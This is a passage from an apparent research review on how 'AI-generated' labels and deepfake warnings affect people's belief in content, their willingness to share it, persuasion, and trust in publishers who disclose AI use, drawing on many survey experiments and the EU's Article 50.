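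Experiments on belief have used far fewer labels. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed people in Germany 12 Instagram-style posts, with three labels for each person in the labelled groups. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, used 24 posts, 12 of them labelled in the fully labelled group. They settled on 24 partly because colleagues got bored and tired in early tests with many more posts. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a single exposure and lists repeated labelling and growing public familiarity with AI as subjects for future research.

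Experiments from different years can roughly indicate whether labels are losing their effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues found in April 2025 that an "AI-generated" label reduced belief that the pictured event had happened by 0.27 standard deviations. They compare this with a reduction of 0.14 in an American experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues from December 2023. The later effect was larger, whereas it should have been smaller if people were getting used to labels. But the countries and posts were different, and participants in 2025 may not have seen many labels before.

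*An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags* (Deng and Qian, 2026) is a registered plan for a trial on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu. The trial would compare several labels among 1,000 users over about a month. It would vary the wording of the label but not how often people see it, so it would not measure habituation unless the researchers added that analysis. The registration, last updated in January, listed the trial as still in development.

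### A study that would test the claim

A direct test of habituation would follow the same people for several weeks. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes a suitable setting, an imitation social media feed in which researchers randomly assign labels and record what people click, like and share. The researchers would also need to vary how many labels people see. One group might see labels on most of the harmless AI content, and another might see them only on a few realistic fakes.

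From time to time, everyone would see a new false post, with a label for a random half of them. Let *k* be the number of labels that a person has already seen. The effect of the next label is then

*D*(*k*) = average belief without the label − average belief with it.

If the habituation argument is right, *D*(*k*) should shrink as *k* grows, and shrink faster when the earlier labels marked harmless content. Without the unlabelled half, researchers could mistake a general change in scepticism for a change in the effect of labels. At the end, some participants would see a label with a new design. If their response recovered, they had probably stopped noticing the old label; if it did not, they had more likely decided that AI labels don't matter.

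Such a study would have to be large. If the effect starts at 0.27 standard deviations and repetition halves it, the study must detect a fall of 0.135. It needs four groups, combining few or many earlier labels with a labelled or unlabelled test post. If each group has *n* people who each give one rating, the standard error of the change is 2/√*n* standard deviations. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5 per cent significance level, 2.8 × 2/√*n* must be no more than 0.135, which requires about 1,720 people in each group, or roughly 6,900 in total. Collecting several ratings from each person would reduce the number, but experiments with a dozen posts and a few hundred people are much too small.

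### Keeping labels noticeable

Irfan wants governments to keep labels, and urges regulators to require independent tests of whether ordinary people understand them and to repeat the tests whenever a platform redesigns its feed. Regular testing could show that a label was losing its force, but it would not prevent the loss.

Changing a label's appearance might slow the decline. It did in the app experiment, though rejections still fell by 11 percentage points. But the designs that held attention best in earlier tests are a poor fit for AI labels, because a red, jiggling notice would make a harmless illustration look dangerous. Subtler changes would avoid this but might attract less attention.

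Another remedy is to label less. Article 50 already leaves out obviously unreal images and much routine editing, so Irfan's flood of labels is more likely under China's broader rules. Hospitals have tried a similar approach, ranking alerts by severity. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that single-site studies have found such systems feasible.

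With AI images, it is harder to agree on what needs a label. Höltervennhoff and colleagues ran five focus groups on this question with 18 people from the EU and the United States. One participant wanted labels on images of politicians and global events but did not care about them on pictures of dogs, pies or cars. Others worried about images that might upset only a few people, and most eventually preferred to label everything. Half also distrusted whoever would run the system. If platforms decided which images were important enough to label, they would gain more of the power that these participants feared.

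A common icon would make labels easier to learn. Irfan argues that when wording and placement differ between platforms, people have to relearn what a label means, and few will bother. But a common icon conflicts with changing the label's appearance, because the consistency that helps people learn an icon also lets them tune it out. Irfan's proposal allows some compromise, since it asks platforms to standardise where labels appear and how they behave without making them look identical.

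Platforms could also keep one fixed icon for AI involvement and use a very different warning for content that fact-checkers have found to be misleading. *The Fog of Warnings*, a journal article that builds on the 2019 work, supports this separation. In its experiments on security warnings, habituation spread less from ordinary notifications to warnings when the two looked different or required different actions. Readers might therefore notice the warning even if they ignore the icon. But someone would have to judge whether each item is misleading, which takes time and invites dispute, and Article 50 does not require anyone to do it.

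## What a label does to the item that carries it

Readers who notice and understand a label may still ignore it. Studies find that an "AI-generated" label usually makes people believe an item slightly less, but has little effect on whether they would share it and no detectable effect on whether it changes their opinion. Deepfakes keep part of their influence on people's judgement even after a warning, when people know they are fake.

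### Perceived accuracy

Altay and Gilardi (2024) established the basic finding in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, which reports two online experiments with 4,976 people. In the first, about 2,000 Americans each saw the same 16 news stories, half of them true, as Facebook-style posts that did not name a source. For each story, some participants saw the original headline and others saw one that ChatGPT wrote from the full article. Half of the participants rated how accurate the headlines were, and the other half rated how likely they were to share them, both on scales from 1 to 6. In some groups, all or half of the AI-written headlines carried a label. One group also saw the label wrongly applied to human-written headlines, and another saw "false" labels on the false headlines.

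The "AI-generated" label lowered the perceived accuracy of AI-written headlines by 0.21 points. The drop was about the same for true and false headlines, and similar for human-written headlines mislabelled as AI-generated. A "false" label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.58 points. Combining the ratings of accuracy and sharing, Altay and Gilardi estimated the effect at 2.66 percentage points for "AI-generated" and 9.33 for "false". Readers were therefore warier of headlines labelled "AI-generated" but did not treat them as false.

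In the same experiment, participants rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the originals when neither carried a label. The label roughly cancelled that advantage, so labelled AI headlines were about as credible as the unlabelled originals.

The second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and the UK, tested why the label had this effect. Some participants saw the label with no explanation. Others first read one of three definitions: a journalist wrote the article and AI polished the text, AI wrote a first draft from a journalist's sources, or AI chose the topic and wrote everything. The label lowered ratings among participants who read no definition or the last one. It had no significant effect among those who read either of the first two. Altay and Gilardi conclude that people assume full automation unless told otherwise.

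Participants' answers support a slightly narrower version of this. Those who had read no definition agreed that "AI-generated" means AI wrote the whole article (an average of 5.11 on a seven-point scale), but tended to disagree that AI had also chosen the topic (3.29). They apparently imagined that a person had told the AI what to write about.

Altay and Gilardi recruited online-panel volunteers, who may react differently from the general public. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, a study by researchers at the London School of Economics (LSE), avoided this problem by using a panel recruited from randomly selected addresses. In mid-2024, 3,861 people in Britain read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence attributing the report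 to ChatGPT. The researchers also varied whether the article gave one side or two, and whether people first read a short explanation of generative AI.

The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or 4.1 per cent of the scale's range. Measured the same way, the drops in Altay and Gilardi's two experiments were 4.2 per cent in the first and 2.4 per cent in the second. The results were similar across three samples and two kinds of text, so a small loss of belief in labelled text is one of the firmer findings in this field.

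The explanation of generative AI made the label less damaging, the opposite of what the LSE researchers expected. Their figures imply a loss of about 0.24 points among people who had not read the explanation and about 0.08 among those who had. The researchers suggest that the explanation made AI seem more normal. If so, the penalty may shrink as people get used to AI-written news. However, this was one of many interactions they tested, and it barely passed the usual threshold for significance.

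### When the label is on a picture

A realistic picture of an event serves as evidence that the event took place, so learning that AI made the picture removes that evidence, whereas text can be true whoever wrote it. Wittenberg and colleagues tested labels on such pictures in two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had already identified as misleading. The experiments varied only the label. Participants said how likely they were to engage with the post, did an unrelated task as a distraction, and then rated how much they believed the post's claims.

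In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, a "false" label by 0.23 and a "manipulated" label by 0.27. The "AI-generated" label had a significantly weaker effect than "manipulated", but the difference between "AI-generated" and "false" could be due to chance. Altay and Gilardi found a much larger gap between those two labels for headlines. The gap may be smaller here partly because a process label on a photograph-like image already conveys much of what a harm label does.

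In the second experiment, some labels said that the image was AI-generated, some that it could mislead people, and some said both. On average, adding the AI message lowered belief by 0.18 standard deviations and adding the warning lowered it by 0.14. A label with both messages lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations compared with no label, the largest effect of any wording. Each message had a somewhat smaller effect when the other was already there. A combined label seems the best choice for reducing belief in misleading images, but somebody must first establish that the image is misleading.

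### Willingness to share

A label that reduces belief in an item may do little to slow its spread. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, participants who saw no labels rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones, yet they were slightly more willing to share the false ones. If a gap that large does not make people prefer to share true headlines, a fall of 0.21 points is unlikely to change sharing much.

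The label lowered willingness to share by 0.12 points in the first experiment and 0.10 in the second, but neither result was statistically significant on its own. Pooling them gives a fall of about 0.10 points, on the edge of significance, so there may be a small effect. Any effect is hard to detect partly because people rarely want to share news at all. Their average answer in the first experiment was 2.29, close to "unlikely", which leaves little room for a label to lower it.

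Participants expected the labels to affect them more than they did. After rating the headlines, 59.8 per cent thought that labels would make them less willing to share. Surveys that ask people to predict their own reactions are therefore likely to exaggerate the effect of labels.

The result was similar for images. Wittenberg and colleagues found that the plain "AI-generated" label changed willingness to share by −0.04 standard deviations in one experiment and −0.07 in the other, neither distinguishable from zero. It also had no clear effect on liking, commenting or looking for more information. "Manipulated" and "false" labels did reduce sharing in the first experiment, but in the second, many of the effects on engagement lost statistical significance once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Harm labels plausibly limit spread more than the plain label does, but the evidence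 for this is weaker than the evidence on belief.

This is not a failure if the rule is meant only to inform people. But sharing a misleading picture of a riot may do more harm than believing it, because each person who shares it exposes others who may never see the label.

### Persuasion

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, measured changes of opinion directly. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans rated their support for one of four policies from 0 to 100, read a message in favour of it, and rated their support again. Few people hold firm views on these policies, which included allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected only factual errors. Everyone assigned to a policy read the same text, but the researchers told some participants that an expert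 AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and named no author to the rest.

The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points. The AI label made no detectable difference. Support rose by 0.11 points more with it than with no label (95 per cent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Compared with the human label, the difference was −1.04 points (−2.89 to 0.80). People had noticed the attribution, since 94.6 per cent of those who saw the AI label believed it.

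At the lower end of the first interval, the label would remove 1.73 of the 9.74 points. The label is therefore unlikely to have cancelled more than about a fifth of the persuasion, but the experiment could easily have missed a loss of a tenth.

Two features of the study's design probably made the label's effect look smaller than it might be elsewhere. The label described the author as an *expert* AI model, which is more flattering than the wording Article 50 requires. And 31 per cent of the people who saw no label guessed that AI had written the message, so part of the comparison group already believed it was AI-written. Gallegos and colleagues also found no significant effect on perceived accuracy or sharing. The larger studies did find a fall in perceived accuracy, and the word "expert" may explain the difference.

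In the LSE experiment, the label lowered perceived accuracy and made people slightly less interested in learning about basic income, by 0.096 points on a four-point scale, but it did not change their support for the policy. The result on support is weaker evidence than it appears, because everyone read the article and nobody reported their support beforehand. We therefore can't tell how far the article persuaded anyone, and if it changed few minds, there was little persuasion for the label to reduce.

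*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar gap between trust and influence in a setting far from news, where people received advice from an AI system designed to flatter them. Among 2,610 people, a basic notice that they were dealing with AI had no significant effect on how they saw the system. Explicit warnings about its flattery lowered trust in it by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the warning and the kind of trust, but had only a limited effect on whether people followed its advice.

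A label can lower trust in a text without weakening its argument, and the reason may be simple. Readers judging whether a report is accurate usually cannot check the facts, so it matters who wrote it, but readers deciding whether colleges should pay athletes can weigh the reasons on the page regardless of who wrote them. Gallegos and colleagues make a similar suggestion, noting that AI-written arguments tend to be factual and logical, a style that people find credible from any source. A vivid personal story might lose more of its persuasive force if readers learned that no person had lived it.

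The loss of trust may also be too small to show up as a loss of persuasion. If a label made a message seem 5 per cent less accurate and persuasion fell in the same proportion, a shift of 9.74 points would become about 9.25, a drop of about half a point. Gallegos and colleagues designed their experiment to detect a difference of three points, so it could have found nothing even if trust and persuasion were tightly linked.

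The result is reassuring for a health agency that has to label accurate advice it drafts with AI. But it should discourage the Commission, which hopes disclosure will reduce manipulation, because a misleading argument will apparently persuade people about as well with a label as without one.

### Influence that survives a warning

People often keep relying on information after learning that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments on this effect, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, Americans watched a secretly filmed official apparently admit to taking a bribe. In the third, British participants watched a vegan influencer apparently confess to eating meat. All the characters were fictional. Participants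 then rated the person's guilt on a scale from −3 (definitely not) through 0 (impossible to say) to +3 (definitely yes).

The second experiment had the most complete design. It used both a real recording of an actor and a deepfake with the same script, and some participants read a warning before the video. Each group had 34 to 40 people.

| Warning before the video | Guilt rating after real recording | Guilt rating after deepfake |
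|---|---|---|
| None | 2.18 | 2.14 |
| General: deepfakes exist | 1.49 | 0.73 |
| Specific: this video is a deepfake | 1.29 | 0.62 |

Another group of 48 watched a version in which background noise covered the confession, and gave an average rating of −0.29. The deepfake without a warning therefore raised the rating by 2.43 points, and the specific warning removed 1.52 of those points, or just over 60 per cent. This effect is large compared with that of labels on headlines, but more than a third of the video's influence remained.

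People who did not believe the warning account for only some of this influence. Of the 47 people who saw the deepfake after either warning and said they thought it was fake, 45 per cent still used its content to conclude that the official was guilty. In the other two experiments, the shares were 54 and 50 per cent.

Those answers are less irrational than they look, because the official existed only in the experiment and the video was almost the only information about him. A participant could reasonably have taken the video as the researchers' way of telling the story, despite the warning about how it was made. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. Viewers would know other things about a real politician, and their loyalties might sway them either way.

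Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, repeated the test with 1,250 UK adults and gave them more background. Participants read a 399-word account of a hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake witness name a local politician as the driver, with or without a warning that the video was a deepfake and its content therefore "likely to be false". The warning reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but people who had read it were still more inclined to blame him than people who had seen no video. The larger sample makes it much less likely that chance explains the earlier result. But the case was again fictional, so the doubt about storytelling remains.

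Both teams used stronger disclosures than the law requires. Their warnings came before the video and explained what a deepfake is, and Spearing and colleagues' warning also cast doubt on the content. An EU icon in the corner of a video does none of this, so it would probably reduce the video's influence less.

### The choice of words

Readers infer from a label how much work the AI did, so publishers might reduce the penalty by describing a smaller role. *Are all uses of AI created equal* (2026), by Patrick Merle, Erika Schneider and Mitch Krueger, tested three terms on 415 Americans. Each read a similar short fashion story, presented as a Reuters article or a company blog post and labelled "AI-influenced", "AI-assisted" or "AI-generated", with a footnote explaining the terms. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the credibility of the message at an average of 5.03 for "influenced",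 4.41 for "assisted" and 3.85 for "generated". The label did not significantly affect the credibility of the source. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* adds that people's knowledge of AI mattered less than the researchers had expected.

The drop of more than a point between "influenced" and "generated" is far larger than any effect of a label on headlines, partly because the researchers excluded people who could not recall which label they had seen. The results therefore describe only readers who noticed the label. The study also had no unlabelled version, so it cannot show whether "AI-influenced" hurts a publisher compared with using no label.

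*Feeling Iffy About Generative AI* (Mattis, Kieslich and de Vreese, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment, in which 683 people judged descriptions that differed in several features at once. Every disclosure of a specific AI task, even a modest one, lowered the perceived trustworthiness of news, though by different amounts. Altay and Gilardi, by contrast, found no significant penalty when people understood that AI had only polished the text. The results may differ partly because comparing descriptions side by side draws attention to AI use that readers would otherwise disregard.

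The three terms describe different ways of working, so publishers cannot simply pick the one that readers like best. "AI-influenced" would be misleading on a story written by AI. The better reason for precise wording is that it prevents readers from assuming too much.

Uncertain labels can make people more inclined to avoid content. *The paradox of AI content labeling* (Gong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in China with 760 people in total. In the first, 371 people watched three short videos about AI with no label, the label "Content generated by AI", or the label "Suspected AI, please verify". They then rated how far they intended to avoid such content on a seven-point scale. The average was 3.37 with no label, 3.67 with the clear label and 4.05 with the ambiguous one. Only the ambiguous label differed significantly from no label, by 0.57 standard deviations. Gong and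 colleagues attribute this to the discomfort of conflicting signals when a video looks real but its label suggests it may not be.

However, the ambiguous label also included the instruction "Please verify", which is unwelcome to someone relaxing with short videos and may have put people off as much as the word "suspected" did. The distinction matters because a platform that relies on detection software often cannot be sure whether a video is AI-generated, so an honest label would have to admit doubt. If doubt drives viewers away, real videos that the software wrongly flags will lose part of their audience.

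### Telling true from false

An informed public needs discernment, which is the gap between how much people believe true items and how much they believe false ones. Lower belief in labelled items is not a benefit in itself, because a reader who believes nothing will never fall for a fake but will also reject every accurate report. The following invented ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, show how a label could change discernment.

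| Invented case | True items | False items | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Label lowers belief equally | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| Label improves discernment | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| Label backfires | 65 | 45 | 20 |

Altay and Gilardi's results match the second row. The label lowered belief in true and false headlines by similar amounts, so it made readers more sceptical but no better at telling true from false. This fits Mitrevska and colleagues' argument that a source label puts an item in a category but supplies no evidence about the item itself. A reader who learns only that AI wrote two headlines has no new reason to doubt one more than the other.

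Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, found the pattern in the last row. In spring 2024, 433 people in China rated eight posts about food and health written by ChatGPT. Four were accurate and four repeated known rumours. Each post could appear with or without a red notice that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". The notice made the accurate posts less credible and the misinformation more credible.

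The AI labels may have made people less sure of their own judgement rather than making falsehoods convincing. Lin and Zhang used a pre-test to choose accurate posts that scored above 3.5 out of 5 and false posts that scored between 1.5 and 2.5. People who became less sure would rate both kinds closer to the middle of the scale, lowering the scores of accurate posts and raising those of false ones. That would still be a bad result for labels, because people would be worse at telling accurate posts from false ones.

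Most other experiments cannot settle the matter because they did not test both true and false items. Wittenberg and colleagues used only misleading images, and the LSE researchers used a single policy article with no false counterpart. The exception is an image experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) reports that labels in that experiment reduced belief in false claims shown with AI-generated pictures, but also made people more sceptical of true claims shown with such pictures.

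A label can still improve discernment across a whole feed if AI content is false more often than other content. Suppose that a label lowers belief in any item by *d*, and that it appears on a share *f* of false items and a share *t* of true ones. If unlabelled items are unaffected, the gap between true and false changes by

*d* × (*f* − *t*).

In another invented case, a feed has 90 true items and 10 false ones. AI made 20 per cent of the true items and 60 per cent of the false ones. Every AI-made item carries a label, and each label lowers belief in its item by 5 points. The gap in average belief between true and false items then grows by 5 × 0.4 = 2 points. But 18 true items carry labels and only 6 false ones do, so the labels lower belief in three true items for every false one.

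Altay and Gilardi attributed the same share of true and false headlines to AI, so *f* and *t* were equal and the formula predicts no improvement. At the other extreme, when Clark and Lewandowsky put a specific warning on the deepfake and none on the real recording, the gap in guilt ratings between the two rose from 0.04 to 1.56. Origin and truth are closely connected in video presented as a record of an event, so an accurate label helps people tell real from fake. The same experiment also showed that mistaken labels can mislead people, since a false deepfake warning on the real recording cut its guilt rating from 2.18 to 1.29.

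This is a reason to expect more from Article 50's rule on deepfakes than from its rule on text. A deepfake, by definition, looks like something it is not, but AI-written text on public affairs may be accurate. If a label makes readers doubt it, they may disregard a correct report about a vaccine, a flood or a change in benefits. Altay and Gilardi count this as a harm and recommend labelling false AI content as false. In Europe, the exemption for edited text limits the harm. Readers can reasonably be more cautious about articles that do not qualify for it, and their assumption that AI wrote the whole article is closer to the truth in those cases. The harm is greater where a law or a publisher's own policy also requires the label on text that an editor has reviewed.

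### Limits of survey experiments

As in the attention studies, participants had more reason to look closely than someone scrolling through a feed. Even so, some of Wittenberg and colleagues' participants said they had missed the label at first. The average effects therefore include people who never noticed the label. The effect could be larger than the surveys suggest among readers who do notice it, but it is probably smaller across all readers of a real feed.

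Researchers also left out cues that readers normally use. Altay and Gilardi's headlines had no source, and Lin and Zhang removed usernames, likes and comments. A reader who knows that a story comes from a trusted newspaper, or from a friend who often shares nonsense, has less need to judge it by an AI label.

These experiments measure sharing and avoidance by asking people what they would do. Stated intentions tend to move in the same direction as behaviour, but the answers are private and have no consequences. A person might share a labelled picture to mock it, or leave it alone for fear of looking gullible.

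Much of the best evidence also dates from 2023 and 2024. When the LSE researchers collected their data, 53 per cent of respondents had heard little or nothing about generative AI, or were unsure. Readers who now use AI every day may find the label less alarming, as the LSE result on familiarity suggests. If they have also seen many fakes, they may instead react to the label with more distrust. Only new experiments with the same materials could show which effect has been stronger.

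## What labels do to unlabelled content and to publishers who disclose

Experiments with images have found that labelling some items slightly increases trust in unlabelled ones, an effect known as implied authenticity. Whether this does harm depends on what the unlabelled items show. Publishers who disclose their use of AI tend to lose some trust, which gives them a reason not to disclose it.

### Treating the label as a verdict

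Höltervennhoff and colleagues designed their image experiment to test what people infer from labels. In April 2025, 1,354 people from the EU and the United States judged 24 social media posts. Half of the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones, and within each kind half made a true claim and half a false one. One group saw no labels. A second group saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image. In the third group, eight images were mislabelled: four AI images had no label, and four human-made ones were labelled "AI-Generated".

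The researchers considered three possible effects of labels. People might examine every post more carefully, examine only the labelled posts more carefully, or take a label as a sign that the claim was false and a missing label as a sign that it was true. The results mostly fit the third possibility. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that saw none. It gives approximate changes for a typical participant and post, derived from the published statistical model.

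| Type of post | Change in the share who believed the claim |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | About 3 points lower |
| True claim, AI image | About 5 points lower |
| False claim, human-made image | About 3 points higher |
| True claim, human-made image | No clear change |

The third row is the most troubling. One of these posts used a real photograph to support a false claim that an unknown species had appeared in Chernobyl. AI labels elsewhere in the feed made people more likely to believe posts like this, even though those labels provide no evidence about such claims. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that people may have expected the platform to label everything that was false. Or the labels may have drawn their attention to AI and away from older tricks, such as cropping a photograph or taking it out of context.

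Labels also made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones overall. The researchers measured this ability as

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *H* is the share of true claims that a person believed, *F* is the share of false claims they believed, and *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A score of zero means that someone believed true and false claims equally often. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

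The instructions may have affected these results. The researchers described the task as identifying posts with false claims, and participants believed only about two in five of the true posts. The researchers also told the groups with labels that the platform had a system for labelling images that might be AI-generated. That probably encouraged people to draw conclusions from a missing label, whereas real platforms seldom explain the labels in their feeds.

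People kept relying on labels even when a third of the labels were wrong. They also distrusted correct labels. In the group where every AI image had a label, 67.3 per cent said they had noticed AI images without one. The question was leading, but the answers suggest that people use a labelling system even when they are sceptical of it.

Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover in their study of headlines. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that misinformation may work differently in text than in images, so the risk may be smaller for written news.

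### A spillover that mostly helped

Pawelczyk and colleagues ran a smaller experiment, but they designed it mainly to look for this spillover and registered their analysis plan in advance. Their 877 participants, all Instagram users in Germany, saw six AI-generated or AI-altered images and six news photographs of real events. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three randomly chosen AI images carried the label "AI-generated" or "Misleading". For each image, participants rated whether the event shown had really happened.

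Both labels lowered belief in the labelled images by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seeing labels also raised belief in unlabelled images by 0.019 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.006 to 0.031), about a fifth of the size of that drop. Pawelczyk and colleagues compare this with a 2020 experiment on fact-checking labels by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, where the rise in belief in unlabelled content was about a third of the size of the drop for labelled content.

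The increase in belief was 0.024 for each real photograph and 0.011 for each unlabelled AI image, though the second figure could be due to chance. The events in the real photographs had happened, so more belief in them was a good result. Over the twelve posts, participants who saw labels gave the three labelled fakes about 0.27 points less belief in total, the three unlabelled fakes about 0.03 more, and the six real photographs about 0.14 more. Labels therefore made this group's judgements more accurate on balance.

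Both experiments showed that labels can increase trust in human-made images. Their conclusions differ because half of the human-made images in the larger experiment came with false claims. The harm from implied authenticity in a real feed therefore depends heavily on how often people use genuine photographs to mislead.

Critics most fear that an unlabelled fake will gain credibility because other fakes carry labels. This effect is plausible, but neither experiment clearly shows it. The German estimate for unlabelled fakes is too uncertain. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people believed more of the false claims with AI images when some of those images lacked labels, but this would happen even if the missing labels only meant fewer warnings. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how social media platforms label content, states that labels can increase belief in unlabelled, misleading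 AI content. It cites both experiments and work by Bechmann and colleagues (2026) in a list of studies that report various drawbacks of labels.

Labelling authentic content as well might reduce the problem. In Pennycook's experiment, a "Verified" label on checked headlines removed the extra trust in unmarked ones. YouTube already shows "Captured with a camera" in a video's description when the metadata supports this. But this label confirms only how the video was recorded, and a genuine recording can still have a false caption. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a study in which people confused the credibility of an image with the credibility of the notice about its origin.

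### Disclosure that makes misinformation more credible

Disclosure can also make the labelled falsehoods themselves more credible, as it did with the health posts that Lin and Zhang tested. They suggest that this happens because of the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people assume that machines are objective and accurate. This assumption would make a factual-sounding rumour easier to believe. For accurate posts, they suggest that a second process has more influence, in which the label reminds readers that no human expert is explaining the subject or taking responsibility for it.

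They did not test either process directly, though some of their data fit the first. On food safety, the label increased the credibility of misinformation less among people with more negative attitudes to AI, as expected if the boost comes from faith in machines. This did not happen on the other topic, disease prevention. A more basic problem with the explanation is that readers do not know in advance which posts are true, so it is unclear why they would think of objective machines when reading rumours and of missing experts when reading accurate advice. A simpler explanation, that labels made people less sure of their answers, would produce the same pattern.

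An American experiment had a better chance of detecting the machine heuristic. Toff and Simon (2023), in *Or they could just not use it?*, predicted that people who distrust journalists would prefer news from a machine. They found no sign of this. An AI label made no difference to trust among people who did not trust the news at all. Lin and Zhang suggest that their results may differ from Western ones because the Chinese public views AI more positively, but nobody has yet compared China and the United States using the same posts.

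Lin and Zhang propose, but have not tested, a second notice telling readers that nobody has independently verified the information. This would give readers a reason for caution that does not depend on what they think of AI, but it might further reduce the credibility of accurate posts.

### What disclosure costs a news outlet

Toff and Simon mainly studied how a label affects trust in the publisher. They showed 1,483 American adults one of three articles written by a commercial AI system, about the film *Barbie*, a BRICS summit or the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden. All appeared under an invented outlet's name, "Intelligent Press". Some participants first saw a notice that the outlet had used AI to generate the article.

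The notice reduced trust in the outlet from 5.9 to 5.5 on a scale from 0 to 10 (about 0.17 standard deviations). It did not change how accurate or fair people thought the article was. Trust fell mainly among people who already trusted the news and those who knew more about how journalists work. If the same holds for real outlets, disclosure may reduce trust most among the readers they most need to keep.

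A list of sources at the end of the article largely offset the loss, which suggests that publishers could reduce it by linking to the reports an AI system drew on. But the result comes from one set of articles by an unknown outlet, and readers may judge a familiar newspaper mainly on its record. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* draws on work with ten real newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland, and reports that disclosure both helped and hurt trust.

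More explanation does not necessarily help. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) report that the Amsterdam laboratory experiment that tracked readers' eyes also measured trust. After each set of four articles, participants could choose to subscribe to the fictional outlet. They could also spend a token to reveal the source of any article, and the researchers led them to believe that tokens were limited.

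| Disclosure | Would subscribe | Tokens spent per article | Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.31 | 9.9 |
| One line | 44% | 0.42 | 10.2 |
| Detailed paragraph | 28% | 0.46 | 9.2 |

The detailed notice lowered trust in lifestyle articles but not political ones, and the one-line notice lowered trust in neither. Subscriptions fell furthest when a detailed notice said that AI had written most of the article, and this was the only statistically significant drop. The percentages imply that 4 of 18 people subscribed in that case, compared with 17 of 34 with no notice. With so few people, a handful of different decisions would have changed the result.

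The order of the sessions adds to the uncertainty, because everyone first read the articles without a notice. Some people may have lost interest in subscribing over the hour. Eight participants also said they had spent a token because they were on the last article, which may have inflated source-checking in the later sessions. Comparing the two kinds of notice avoids this problem, since participants saw both at the same stage, but the groups had only 16 and 18 people.

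The rise in source-checking, if it is real, counts in favour of disclosure, because looking at the source helps readers judge the article, which is one purpose of labels. Prajod and colleagues planned to treat source-checking as a sign of distrust, but participants mentioned interest in the topic more often than trust as a reason for checking. Most participants also preferred the detailed notice to the short one, even though people who saw it were less willing to subscribe.

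### The penalty outside journalism

The broadest evidence comes from work other than news. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants in total, in which people trusted a person or organisation less after it disclosed using AI. In examples from these experiments given in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), trust fell by 16 per cent for a professor who used AI for grading, 18 per cent for firms that used it in advertisements and 20 per cent for graphic designers.

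In Schilke and Reimann's study, trust fell even when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed it. This conflicts with Altay and Gilardi's finding that readers did not significantly penalise headlines when they understood that AI had only polished the text. One possible reason is that readers can believe a report and still think less of the journalist for using AI. Altay and Gilardi's participants judged whether a headline was accurate, while Schilke and Reimann's judged the person or organisation behind the work.

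*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), a follow-up by Schilke and Reimann, examined what causes the loss of trust. People's written answers and an experiment with a fictional scenario indicated that disclosure makes the work seem less typical of the profession, the worker less committed and the result less authentic. This fits Toff and Simon's finding that trust in the outlet fell while ratings of the article did not.

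Publishers who don't disclose their use of AI also take a risk. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when someone else exposed the use of AI than when the user admitted it. Long found a similar pattern in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, a study of 1,500 people who read a public health message. People who were told about the AI at the start found the message less credible and retained 17 per cent less of the information, but the institution kept its credibility. When people learned about the AI only afterwards, their trust in the source fell substantially. However, people who had not been told did not suspect that AI had written the message, so a publisher of competent work may reasonably expect its use of AI to go unnoticed.

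### Engagement with labelled posts

Publishers on social media also need people to react to their posts, and evidence on whether labels reduce engagement is mixed. *Drowning in AI Slop* cites two 2026 studies (Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer; Carney, Riveros and Tully) as reporting that engagement can fall when content carries an AI label. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* describes two survey experiments with 11,044 people, in which labels on AI-generated images made people less willing to share political news posts.

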